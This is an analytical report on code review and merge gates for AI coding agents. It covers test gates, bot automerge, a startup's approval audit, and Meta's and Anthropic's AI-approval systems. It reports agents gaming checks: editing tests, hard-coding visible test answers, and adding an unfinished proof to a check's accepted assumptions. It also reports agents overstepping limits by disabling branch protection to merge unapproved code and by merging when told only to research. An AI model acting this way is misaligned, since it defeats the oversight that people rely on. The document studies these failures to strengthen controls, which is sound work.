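Shared instructions can mislead both the agent and the reviewer, even if nobody edits them during a review. If AGENTS.md contains a mistaken rule about how the checkout page should work, the agent may follow it when writing the code and the reviewer may follow it when checking. The reviewer also receives the pull request's title and description, which the agent writes for its own changes, so the agent's misreading of a task can reach the reviewer.

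GitHub could keep the convenience by having Copilot follow the new instructions when it comments and the already merged ones when it gives an approval that counts. Projects can already name code owners for the instruction files, so that any change to them needs a particular person's approval, and leave those files off the list of paths that Copilot may approve.

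## Automated tests as a condition for merging code

A project can also refuse to merge a change until automated tests pass. Tests take little effort to run once someone has written them, so a project can run them on every change, including changes that nobody will read. Projects that let agents write more code than people can review depend heavily on this requirement.

### From commit to merge

When Ana pushes a new commit to her checkout branch, the CI service reads the project's workflow file, copies the code onto a machine and runs the commands in the file. It then reports a status, such as success or failure, for that commit. If Ana then commits even a one-line change, the old result no longer satisfies the requirement, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*.

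Branch protection checks only the status of each required check and doesn't run or inspect the tests themselves. It accepts "skipped" and "neutral" as well as "success", so a failure can get through. For example, if the test job runs only after a build job and the build fails, GitHub skips the test job, and the skipped job may not block the merge.

Ana's change can also pass every test and still break the shop. Suppose she renames a function while Ben, in another pull request, adds code that calls it by its old name. Each change works with the current main branch, but the code breaks once both are merged. A project can prevent this by requiring every branch to include the latest main branch before merging, but then everyone else has to update and retest whenever somebody merges.

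A merge queue automates this. As GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* explains, GitHub creates a temporary branch that combines Ana's change with the latest main branch, and another that also includes Ben's change, which is next in line. The checks run on both. Here the second fails, so GitHub removes Ben's pull request from the queue and merges Ana's. If the first had failed, GitHub would have removed Ana's and tested Ben's again without it. Projects with unreliable tests can relax the rule so that only the last combination in a group has to pass.

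### What the author can still control

Requiring code to pass automated tests before it is merged is a form of separation of duties, because a machine runs the tests and its results don't depend on deadlines or on how confidently an agent describes its own work. But this only separates running the tests from writing the code. The code's author may still influence which commands the machine runs, what output the tests require, and how the result is recorded.

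By default, any person or program with write access can set the status of any check, according to GitHub's *Status checks*. An agent with that access could mark its own commit as passing without running the tests, and a faulty script could record a failure as a pass. A project can stop other accounts from reporting a result by accepting the status only from a particular app.

That doesn't help if the author changes what the app runs. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that, for an ordinary pull request, GitHub takes the workflow file from a trial merge that includes the author's changes. Ana could therefore edit the file so that the required job runs fewer tests, and the right app would still report success.

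GitHub has another trigger, `pull_request_target`, that takes the workflow file from the default branch instead. Since December 2025 it has done so whichever branch the pull request targets (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). But these runs can have access to the project's secrets, so using one to run a stranger's code can expose them. Attackers have exploited this often enough that GitHub scheduled the trigger to be blocked by default in affected public repositories from 2 December 2026.

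The tests themselves are harder to deal with, because an agent often submits them in the same pull request as the code.

### A misread requirement

Suppose the shop's specification says that shipping is free if the customer pays at least $50 for the goods, and otherwise costs $5. The agent takes the $50 to mean the listed price, before any discount, and writes this function:

```python
def shipping_fee(price, discount):
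    return 0 if price >= 50 else 5
```

It then writes four tests from the same reading.

| Listed price | Discount | Customer pays | Fee the test expects | Fee the code returns | Correct fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0 | $60 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $50 | $0 | $50 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $40 | $0 | $40 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| $60 | $20 | $40 | $0 | $0 | **$5** |

All four tests pass, so the gate opens. The tests also look thorough. They run every line, cover both outcomes and include the exact threshold. If someone deliberately broke the code by changing `>=` to `>`, the $50 test would catch it. Yet, as in the earlier payment example, a hundred more tests from the same misreading would pass too. (A computer proof checker has a similar limit, since it can't tell whether a formal statement is what somebody meant to prove.)

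The last test is harmful because it will fail when somebody corrects the function. But it also gives people the best chance of finding the mistake. A manager who can't read the code may still notice that a $60 basket with a $20 discount shouldn't ship free. If people only have time to read part of what an agent submits, the expected results in its tests may be a good place to start.

### Bots that already merge without a reviewer

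Projects were letting software merge its own proposals before coding agents became common. Bots such as Dependabot and Renovate propose an update when a new version of a dependency appears. With automatic merging on, Renovate merges the update once the tests pass and assigns reviewers only if they fail. In one mode, it opens a pull request only if the tests fail, so a successful update appears only as a commit on the main branch.

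A rule that every pull request needs an approval interferes with automatic merging. Renovate's documentation suggests either exempting the bot from the rule or installing helper apps that approve all of its automatically merging pull requests. GitHub's *Automate Dependabot with Actions* includes a short script that approves Dependabot's pull requests. Exempting the bot seems better, because the record then shows that nobody reviewed the update. A helper app's approval looks like a second opinion, even though the app approves all of these pull requests without reviewing them.

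Projects usually attach conditions to automatic merging. Renovate's maintainers advise automating only the updates that a team would merge without reading the code, and they recommend good test coverage for packages used in production. Many projects automatically merge only minor and patch releases, which aren't supposed to break anything. The University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot* explains that teams there choose a level according to how much they trust their own tests. The cautious level allows patches and similar small updates, while the default since August 2026 also allows minor versions. The approving bot works only on weekdays, when someone is more likely to be around to undo a bad update.

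Some projects also make Dependabot wait before it proposes a newly released version. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had adopted a waiting period by the end of April 2026, most commonly seven days. Security was the main motive. In March 2026, for instance, someone used a compromised account to publish versions of the JavaScript package axios that installed a remote access trojan. An update like that can pass a project's tests, because they check whether the program still works and don't look for malicious code. A delay gives other people time to discover the problem, but only if somebody examines the new version during the waiting period.

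Tests also miss many ordinary faults. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (2024) describes work by Hejderup and Gousios, who found that projects' tests detected on average 47% of artificial faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect ones. Perhaps for this reason, full automation was far from universal. A 2023 study by He and colleagues, cited by Tanaka and colleagues, reported that third-party automation merged about 8% of Dependabot's pull requests.

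Even so, passing tests are stronger evidence for a dependency update than for an agent's pull request. The package's developers usually know nothing about the tests of the projects that use it, and the bot doesn't rewrite the package to make those tests pass. A coding agent can keep rewriting its own code until the tests pass, so the success of these bots is weak support for letting agents merge under the same conditions.

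### What agents do when tests decide

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents would violate their instructions to pass a test. They made two impossible versions of each of 349 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects and 103 self-contained programming problems. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer. In the other, the tests contradict each other. Agents had instructions to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if any were wrong. An agent that follows these instructions should fail every task, so any pass means that the agent violated them.

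The eight models were GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 passed 76% of the bug-fixing tasks with one wrong test. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Some agents changed the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases specially. They did this much less often on the small problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% with one wrong test.

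These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work, where an honest solution usually exists. The setup also pushed agents towards shortcuts by returning failed attempts for another try. When Zhong and colleagues let agents hand the task to a human instead, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory bug-fixing tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Opus 4.1 improved much less. A merge gate normally accepts only code that passes its tests, so a project that uses agents should give them a way to report that a test is wrong.

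Asking another model to catch the shortcuts worked only partly. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 detected 86–89% of them on the small problems but only 42–65% on the bug-fixing tasks. In one case, Opus 4 accepted the excuse that the shortcut preserved compatibility with older versions.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested newer models on possible tasks. Their 30 assignments range from a program that reads a common data format, in about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Held-out tests, which it never sees, combine the features in ways that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, and a held-out test would do both in one query. The measure is the gap

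Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The models included GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Nearly all runs scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and held-out scores. Large gaps were more common on large tasks. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

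Zhao and colleagues call this a "reward hacking gap", which makes it sound more deliberate than it usually was. In one extreme case, an agent produced a supposed compiler that only stored the answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure discarded it because its visible score was lower. Such exploits were rare, and more often the agent had built features that worked separately but failed in combination. Combining features is also harder than building them separately, so some gap would be likely even if an agent never tried to game the tests.

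Zhong and colleagues generally saw more cheating from more capable models, while Zhao and colleagues saw smaller gaps. This apparent conflict arises partly because passing an impossible test can take ingenuity, while passing SpecBench's held-out tests takes the skill to build a working system. Neither benchmark includes models released after May 2026, so current rates could be quite different.

### Taking the tests out of the author's hands

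The simplest remedy is to let an agent read the tests but not change them. In ImpossibleBench, this stopped agents from passing by editing tests and largely preserved their performance on ordinary tasks. It was especially effective with Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. But an agent could still write code that treats the tested cases specially. The rule is also inconvenient when a feature is supposed to change, because somebody else has to update the tests.

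A project can instead let the agent propose changes to tests but give the tests a separate owner. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a setting that requires approval from a chosen team when a pull request touches files matching a pattern. The pattern should cover the workflow files and test settings as well as the tests. Reviewing these changes takes a lot of time, because most new features come with new tests and the patterns can't distinguish adding a test from weakening one. The setting also requires teams, so it isn't available for repositories owned by an individual user.

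An organisation can stop authors from changing the test run by keeping the workflow file in another repository and requiring it everywhere. GitHub's *Requiring workflows with repository rules is generally available* (2023) announced this feature for Enterprise Cloud customers, with the option to fix the exact version of the file. GitHub ignores any filters in the file that would limit which changes trigger the run. Somebody has to maintain the central file and make it work for many projects. If the workflow runs whatever tests are on the author's branch, the author still decides what those tests check, so it needs to include its own tests or fetch them from a place the author can't edit.

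Held-out tests go further because the agent can't see them. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, cheating fell to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. A project can avoid some of that loss by showing the agent one set of tests and hiding another, as SpecBench does. The project then has to write and maintain two sets, and an open-source project has to keep one of them private. If a hidden test is wrong, whoever wrote the code can't easily point out the error.

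Hidden tests become less hidden with use, because each rejection reveals something about them. Sion and April's proposed process limits this by giving the agent an example of the failure but not the test code. More visible tests are no substitute for hidden ones. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. In the shipping example, a hidden test helps only if its author understands that the $50 applies after the discount.

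## Bashi AI: a twelve-week audit of who approved each change

When a project requires a second person's approval, GitHub identifies that person only by their account. At Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, coding agents worked through the engineers' own accounts, so an approval under the technical lead's name could come from the lead or from an agent. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines twelve weeks of the company's records to see what they can establish about who approved each change. Manji, the technical lead, had access to records outsiders rarely see, but also directed the agents and chose which incidents to log.

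### The company and the rule

Bashi AI's software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for analysts at credit funds. Prospective clients asked how the company protects those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. In this kind of audit, an outside accountant examines a company's controls against the *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) of the AICPA, the American professional body for accountants.

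The relevant criterion is CC8.1, on managing changes. As Kirkpatrick (2019) quotes it in *SOC 2 Academy*, a company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" to meet its objectives. This wording doesn't specify who must approve a change, but Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* summarises the AICPA's 2022 guidance on the criteria as separating duties so that nobody can approve or test their own work. Manji reads CC8.1 as leaving the method to the company, and Bashi AI chose to offer approval by someone other than the author as its evidence.

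Under its rule, code could enter the main branch or production only through a pull request that had passed a required test and had approval from an account other than the author's. The rule did not cover merges between working branches.

Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at once. One session coordinated the work and merged pull requests, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others built features. All of these sessions used Manji's GitHub login, which also had permission to change the branch protection settings. The two engineers ran agents through their own accounts.

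### Recomputing the rule for every merge

GitHub was supposed to enforce the rule, but Manji checked each merge again from the records. Before the merge, someone other than the author must have approved the exact version that the team merged. The approval doesn't count if GitHub later dismissed it or the same reviewer replaced it with a different verdict. The required test must also have passed on that version before the merge. If there were several runs, only the last one to start before the merge counts.

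Call the merged version *h* and the time of the merge *t*. Let *a* be an approval that still stood at the merge, and *r* the last test run on *h* that started before *t*. A merge meets the rule if

(∃*a*: account(*a*) ≠ author ∧ version(*a*) = *h* ∧ time(*a*) < *t*) ∧ (result(*r*) = success ∧ end(*r*) < *t*).

If no test run started before the merge, the second half is false. On a protected branch with enforcement on, the condition should always hold, so the recalculation is mainly useful for finding merges made on unprotected branches or while protection was off. It also catches tools that misreport a test result. The recalculation took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, few enough that a team could repeat it on a schedule.

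GitHub's records don't show which actions came from agents, so Manji searched the saved session transcripts for approval and merge commands and matched them to GitHub's events. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. The transcripts go back only to 14 September, because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days, but they cover the whole time the team worked under the rule.

### What the records showed

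The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and Manji linked 657 of them to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming an agent as co-author. The other 428 had no marker, but Manji linked them to agents because they came from the lead's account, which agents used for nearly everything. The transcripts support this inference, since they contain the commands that opened 330 of the 342 unmarked pull requests Manji could check.

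Leaving out 63 updates by a dependency bot, the results were as follows.

| Period and destination | Merges | Met the rule |
|---|---|---|
| To 27 September, when administrators could usually skip approval | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, when sessions sometimes suspended the rule | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October, into the main branch | 263 | 263 |
| From 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

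From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch met the rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent session had submitted from the lead's account. In 57 of those 71, the engineer's change also carried agent markers. One agent had built the change and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub showed one person approving another's work.

From 28 September, the lead's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and a session submitted every one of those approvals. Most went through a script that first confirmed that all the tests had passed.

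Manji had made some of the merge decisions and had a session pass them on, and had left others to sessions with instructions to review the code critically. Nobody recorded which were which, so no one can now establish who decided the 71 merges. The number merged without a human decision could be anywhere from zero to 71.

These approvals still gave some protection against a dishonest engineer, because the engineer who submitted a change did not control the session that reviewed it. They gave less protection against honest mistakes, because the engineer's agent and the reviewing agent were both Claude Code sessions and may well have shared blind spots.

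The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, and the lead's sessions had submitted 185 of them. This looks more like ordinary review by a second person, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, and one engineer reported using agents to review code.

### An account is not a decision

Chung and Hassan (2026) had already noticed a related problem in public projects. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, they studied 29,585 pull requests involving coding agents, mostly from mid-2025, and found only 54 that an automated account had merged. In 33 of those, a person had reviewed the change first and the bot had only carried out the merge. For the other 21, it was unclear from the logs whether a person had made the decision.

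Bashi AI had the opposite problem, because its agents acted under people's names. Chung and Hassan identified agents by GitHub's bot label or by words such as "copilot" in the account name, and counted every other account as human. Their method would probably have classified all the merges through Manji's account as human. Their finding that people hold nearly all the authority to merge may overstate human control in projects where agents use people's accounts.

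Even a genuine approval by a person shows little about what that person did. GitHub stores the same approval whether the reviewer spent an hour on the code or never read it. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the documentation of four coding agents with the terms of service of seven companies. Several of the terms make users responsible for checking what the agent produces, but Farrag and Saber found no document describing a record that would show whether a user had done so.

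### How agents got around the rule

The lead's account could both approve changes and switch off the approval requirement, so the sessions could too. On 25 September, one session extended the requirement to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it again. That session and its helpers merged nine pull requests without approval before restoring it.

Over the next week, scripts run by agents repeatedly suspended branch protection, let one merge through, and restored it, once within ten seconds. Most of this happened under a recorded emergency change while the team was fixing a security problem. That week, 17 merges into protected branches broke the rule. Someone later approved 13 of them, but nobody approved the other four. Every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session, although the transcripts would not show changes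 made through GitHub's website.

Agents can also weaken a check by editing it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which agents translated a proof from quantum computing theory into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. When an automated check failed because part of the proof was unfinished, an agent added the gap to the check's list of accepted assumptions. An audit caught this fourteen minutes later, and the edit never reached the main branch.

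On 1 October, a script at Bashi AI also wrongly recorded four merges as having passed the required test, because it checked each pull request's overall status instead of the test itself. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. Protection was suspended at the time, so nothing else stopped the merges.

In another incident, agents had split a redesign into eight pull requests, each building on the one below, and an engineer had approved them all. On 14 October, the coordinating session merged the top seven in 58 seconds, working from the top down. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so six were merged with outdated approvals and before the tests had run. This broke no rule because the merges were between working branches. When the combined change reached the main branch, GitHub dismissed the old approval and the engineer had to approve it again.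 An auditor looking at the history would still see seven merges by the technical lead, six of them with outdated approvals.

GitHub also doesn't enforce conditions written into an approval. Around the end of the study, an engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition", that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged them without the fix. The engineer later submitted the fix for one of them separately. Requesting changes would have been a better way to state the condition, because it doesn't count as an approval.

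Written instructions were a weak defence. In August, an agent with orders to do research and take no action merged two pull requests anyway. The team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents between 21 September and 8 October, but only 3 had a mechanism to enforce them. Another 7 were partly enforced, and 35 were only text that a later session might or might not see. (A model helped to classify these, and no second person checked the classification.)

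### When review was worth the effort

Manji also asked the two engineers how they reviewed changes. One usually read a good part of the code but not every line. Review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. The other engineer said they read more of the code, looked closely at the tests the agent had written, and watched for needless complexity.

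Both engineers found review most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code they were reading. The first engineer ran one test five times, and it failed three times, although it had passed in CI. The agent's change had been "green by luck", and the team fixed it before merging. The second engineer gave the example of trying boundary values, and thought review added little when it meant only reading the changes, "like a model would". The first engineer also saw little value in reapproving a change when only its branch had been updated.

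Two people's answers aren't enough to establish how well review works, and the two may have been less critical because Manji is their manager. But their account fits the earlier shipping example, where someone who read only the agent's code and tests could easily have missed the mistake. The first engineer's method has a similar weakness, because checking what an agent found doesn't reveal what it overlooked.

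### Separate identities for agents

Manji's main recommendation is to give each agent role its own GitHub identity and let only people hold the credentials for approving changes. Agents could still write code, comment on it and merge approved changes. GitHub's rule against counting the requester's approval has a similar aim, but it covers only GitHub's own coding agent.

A separate account isn't enough, because on GitHub an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. Manji therefore suggests listing only people as code owners and requiring a code owner's approval, so that agents' approvals don't count. Only people should be able to change the protection settings. The team should also record every change to those settings and require someone other than the last person to push code to approve that code.

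Another proposal is to record which session submitted each action and whose decision it was carrying out. If the agent can write this record itself, the record is another form of self-certification. The person who made the decision has to confirm it through an account that no agent can use, which may be hard to guarantee if agents run on a computer where that person is already logged in.

If Bashi AI had followed this advice from 3 October, Manji would have had to approve about five more pull requests a day in person, or let them wait. That seems manageable, since the engineers' accounts typically recorded six or seven approvals on the days they were used for reviews. But following the advice would only guarantee that a person had approved each change, and Manji could still have approved them without reading much. Manji wants teams to state what an approval means, for example that a person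 checked the agents' findings and accepted the change but did not necessarily read every line.

Some tools make it easy to confuse agents with people. Farrag and Saber report that Claude Code replies to review comments under the user's own account, with only a label in the text to distinguish its replies from the user's. NIST is considering standards for this. Its draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), starts from the premise that organisations should treat agents as identifiable entities, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Galluzzo (2026) notes in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

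### What an auditor would see

No auditor had assessed Bashi AI's evidence when Manji wrote the study. Manji expects an auditor to examine changes that reached production. By 16 October, these included 43 of the 71 merges that relied on an agent-submitted approval. Without an explanation, the auditor would probably assume that the lead had given those approvals personally.

The audit criteria don't yet specify whether AI agents can approve changes. Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026) confirms that the 2017 criteria, with the 2022 guidance, still applied in August 2026. In *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG expects the next version to cover AI. An auditor might accept a disclosed process in which a named person takes responsibility for agents' approvals, or might insist that a person review each change. Manji's study can't determine which, and one startup with two weeks of uninterrupted enforcement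 provides little evidence for a general standard.

Three days after the study period ended, the agents were still using the lead's account. Bashi AI had put in place one of the eight measures on Manji's checklist for other teams during the study, making its merge scripts read the required test itself. Manji planned to introduce separate identities and some of the other measures before the audit, and to tell the auditor about the approvals agents had submitted.

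## Meta and Anthropic: letting AI reviewers approve some changes

Bashi AI required approval from a second account, though an agent sometimes used that account. Meta and Anthropic no longer require a second person to approve every change, and some changes enter their shared code after automated review alone.

### More code than people can review

Agents now write code faster than people can read it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, while the amount of code in each change that a person merged roughly doubled. If both figures cover the same work, reviewers had about three times as much code to read for each developer. Fewer changes got a review within a day, and some large groups had thousands waiting. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan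 Westlee Lunt, 2026) reports that changes per day in Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

Other companies seem to have the same problem. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, with sponsorship from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* that 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code that those agents had written. Since 82% also said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, much of this AI review must be in addition to human review.

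A team can also gradually review less of its work without adopting a new rule. Trellis (2026) compared its records from before and after its developers started using AI tools and found that merged pull requests rose from 178 to 277 a month. Reviewers raised about as many objections per reviewed change as before, but developers merged a larger share of their low-risk changes without any review.

### How Meta's RADAR works

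Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) system approves changes that pass a series of checks and sends the rest to people.

Suppose Meta's coding agent, RACER, deletes a function that no other code uses. RADAR first checks the record of the "runbook" RACER followed, which is a prewritten prompt for one kind of task. The runbook must have caused no production incidents (faults that affect the live service) in the previous 60 days. People must rarely have rejected its changes or reverted them (undone them after merging), and it must have enough merged changes to judge it by. RADAR can therefore treat identical edits from two runbooks differently if one has a worse record.

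The change also must not touch open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), or code that needs extra reviews. RADAR blocks runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that agents don't change the testing system without human oversight.

Next, a machine-learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident and gives it a risk score. The score ranks changes against each other, so a limit of 20% lets through only the safest fifth.

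Finally, a language model reads the code. It looks for signs of safety, such as deleting dead code or adding tests, and signs of danger, such as logic errors or a way to bypass a login. Every part of the change must fall into a safe category, and the model's confidence must be at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of danger sends the change to a person. If the change passes every check, RADAR gives people a set time to reject it, then merges it. Each runbook also has a daily limit, ranging from 10 to 2,000 changes.

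The requirements depend on who or what wrote the change.

| Source of the change | Risk-score limit | Language-model review | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script with no AI in it | None | None | Of the script, once |
| Trusted RACER runbook | Safest 50% | Yes | None |
| Other AI agents | Safest 20% | Yes | None |
| Person | Safest 5% by default | Yes | After merging, or none if the change passes stricter checks |

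The first row resembles Wikipedia's approval of bots. A fixed script is as predictable as one of those bots. The limit for people is the strictest, presumably because a person's next change is hard to predict. They must also belong to an on-call rotation, so that somebody is available if the change breaks something.

### RADAR's safety record

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. They report that the changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

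Most of this difference could come from the selection of changes, so it isn't strong evidence for AI review. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score designed to flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 times the average rate, and the others at 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44 times. The unflagged changes would have about a thirteenth of the incident rate of the flagged ones even if the language-model reviewer contributed nothing. RADAR's limits are stricter than those in the example, and it also excludes sensitive code. The paper doesn't include the more informative comparison with equally low-risk changes that people reviewed.

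The rates also cover every change RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't merge. Some of those probably went to a human reviewer, and any that nobody merged could not have caused an incident.

At one point Meta relaxed a risk-score limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say that safety held up, but they give only the rates after the change, so readers can't check this. They add in a footnote that experts reviewed the incidents by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This finding is more relevant than the comparison of rates, though the experts already knew what had gone wrong.

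The paper reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. Perhaps human-reviewed changes took several times as long to close. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in the median time spent on review, which is at least possible.

### PyTorch GreenLight

PyTorch (2026), the open-source machine-learning project that began at Meta, announced in May that it would build its own version of RADAR. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the resulting tool, GreenLight, lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from PyTorch's maintainers.

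Meta's RADAR leaves open-source code to human reviewers, and GreenLight extends AI approval to some of that code. Limiting GreenLight to maintainers reduces the danger, because strangers can't use it to get code into the project. But GreenLight also removes a check on each maintainer. If someone stole a maintainer's account, as happened with the axios package, a second reviewer might be the only person in a position to notice.

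PyTorch would also consider merging code that nobody has reviewed if the program that verifies it has been reviewed. It had no precedent for this in May. The idea fits the shipping example, where a person was more likely to spot the mistake in the expected results than in the code.

### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. When an engineer asks Claude to change how the program displays errors, for example, Claude runs the tests before anyone opens a pull request, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.

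Once the pull request is open, the usual required tests run. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each reported bug is real, and a separate review covers security. Any unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. This gives the team's reviewer more power than the version Anthropic first sold to customers. Anthropic's *Code Review* says that version's findings "don't approve or block your PR".

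A classifier then estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval, including billing, the program's automatic updater and the files that control the tests. An agent's approval never counts as a person's, so it isn't presented as a second person's review.

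After the merge, Anthropic releases the new version to its employees first, then gradually to customers. The author and the on-call engineer watch for problems and can switch off the feature or revert the change. The team's rule is "You land it, you own it". In the LeadDev survey, 48% of respondents similarly said that if AI agents wrote, reviewed and merged a change, the person who requested it was accountable. Only 14% chose the person who approved it.

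The Claude Code team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author. An engineer on the team who misunderstood a task could be the only person to see the change. By contrast, a person who gives a task to GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, can't supply a required approval for the result.

Agents also handle much of the back-and-forth in review. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that an agent can fix an issue from a review before the author gets back to it. This saves time, but one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

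The team watches its revert and incident rates to judge whether less human review is safe. If these rise, Wang writes, the team has only moved human time from review to fixing faults. Between June and September, the team's merges more than doubled, while the share it reverted fell by over 40%. Users, however, are affected by the total number of faults, which can rise even when the share of reverted merges falls. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, reverts would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The share could also fall simply because agents make more small, safe changes.

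Reviews also help engineers learn what their colleagues are doing. Wang calls this the second job of code review, and Adams and colleagues warn that engineers could learn less this way as automated approval spreads. Nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of the code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). This could make the remaining human approvals less useful, because a reviewer who doesn't know the surrounding code is less likely to see what a change might break.

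### The version that Anthropic sells

In late November, Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). Customers can write a policy that sets how many human reviewers different files need and where Claude may approve changes.

Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes how changes can merge without independent review. The author can count as one of the required people, so a policy that requires one person may mean that nobody else looks at the change. A policy that requires no people can let a bot's change merge unseen. Claude can also approve a change that nothing has reviewed, because allowing it to approve doesn't start a review. Customers have to make a review a condition of approval themselves.

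Claude Approvals improves on GitHub's version in one respect: it reads its policy from the default branch, so an author can't loosen the policy within the pull request it applies to. But Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, objects that Anthropic's permissive starter policy leaves the files that steer agents unguarded. Mawer also argues that a classifier should be able to add reviewers but never remove them, so that a mistake would waste someone's time instead of letting a risky change through. This rule would save much less human time, though, and saving time is the reason for having the classifier.

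### How separate the AI approver is from the author

Claude writes most of Claude Code and also reviews it. The developer who blogs as paddo points out that the team's post never mentions a different model, and that several Claude reviewers can share a blind spot. In paddo's own logs, models from other companies carried out 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. Of these, 29 found at least one serious bug, but the bugs came from only about 10 changes. Paddo acknowledges that these figures are rough. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the bugs were introduced after Claude's review. Paddo also didn't compare the results with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs.

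Adams and colleagues don't say whether the same language model writes and reviews code at Meta. But RADAR's risk score comes from a separate model that predicts incidents, so it is less likely to repeat a language model's misreading of the code. That protection depends on the settings. The paper says in one place that one organisation within Meta effectively bypasses the score for bots and relies on the language model, although elsewhere it says the 50% limit for trusted runbooks applies there.

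The Claude Code team clearly separates context, at least for the agent that reviews a change before the pull request opens. Separate context doesn't help if the engineer's request was wrong and the reviewer judges the change against that request. RADAR's reviewer reads the code change, but the paper doesn't specify what else it sees.

Neither system lets the author of an ordinary change decide how much review it gets, but the controls are weaker for teams and organisations. Each organisation within Meta can set its own risk limits, so a group with a long review queue can loosen the checks on its own code. At Anthropic, the team that wants to merge faster also develops the AI reviewer that makes this possible.

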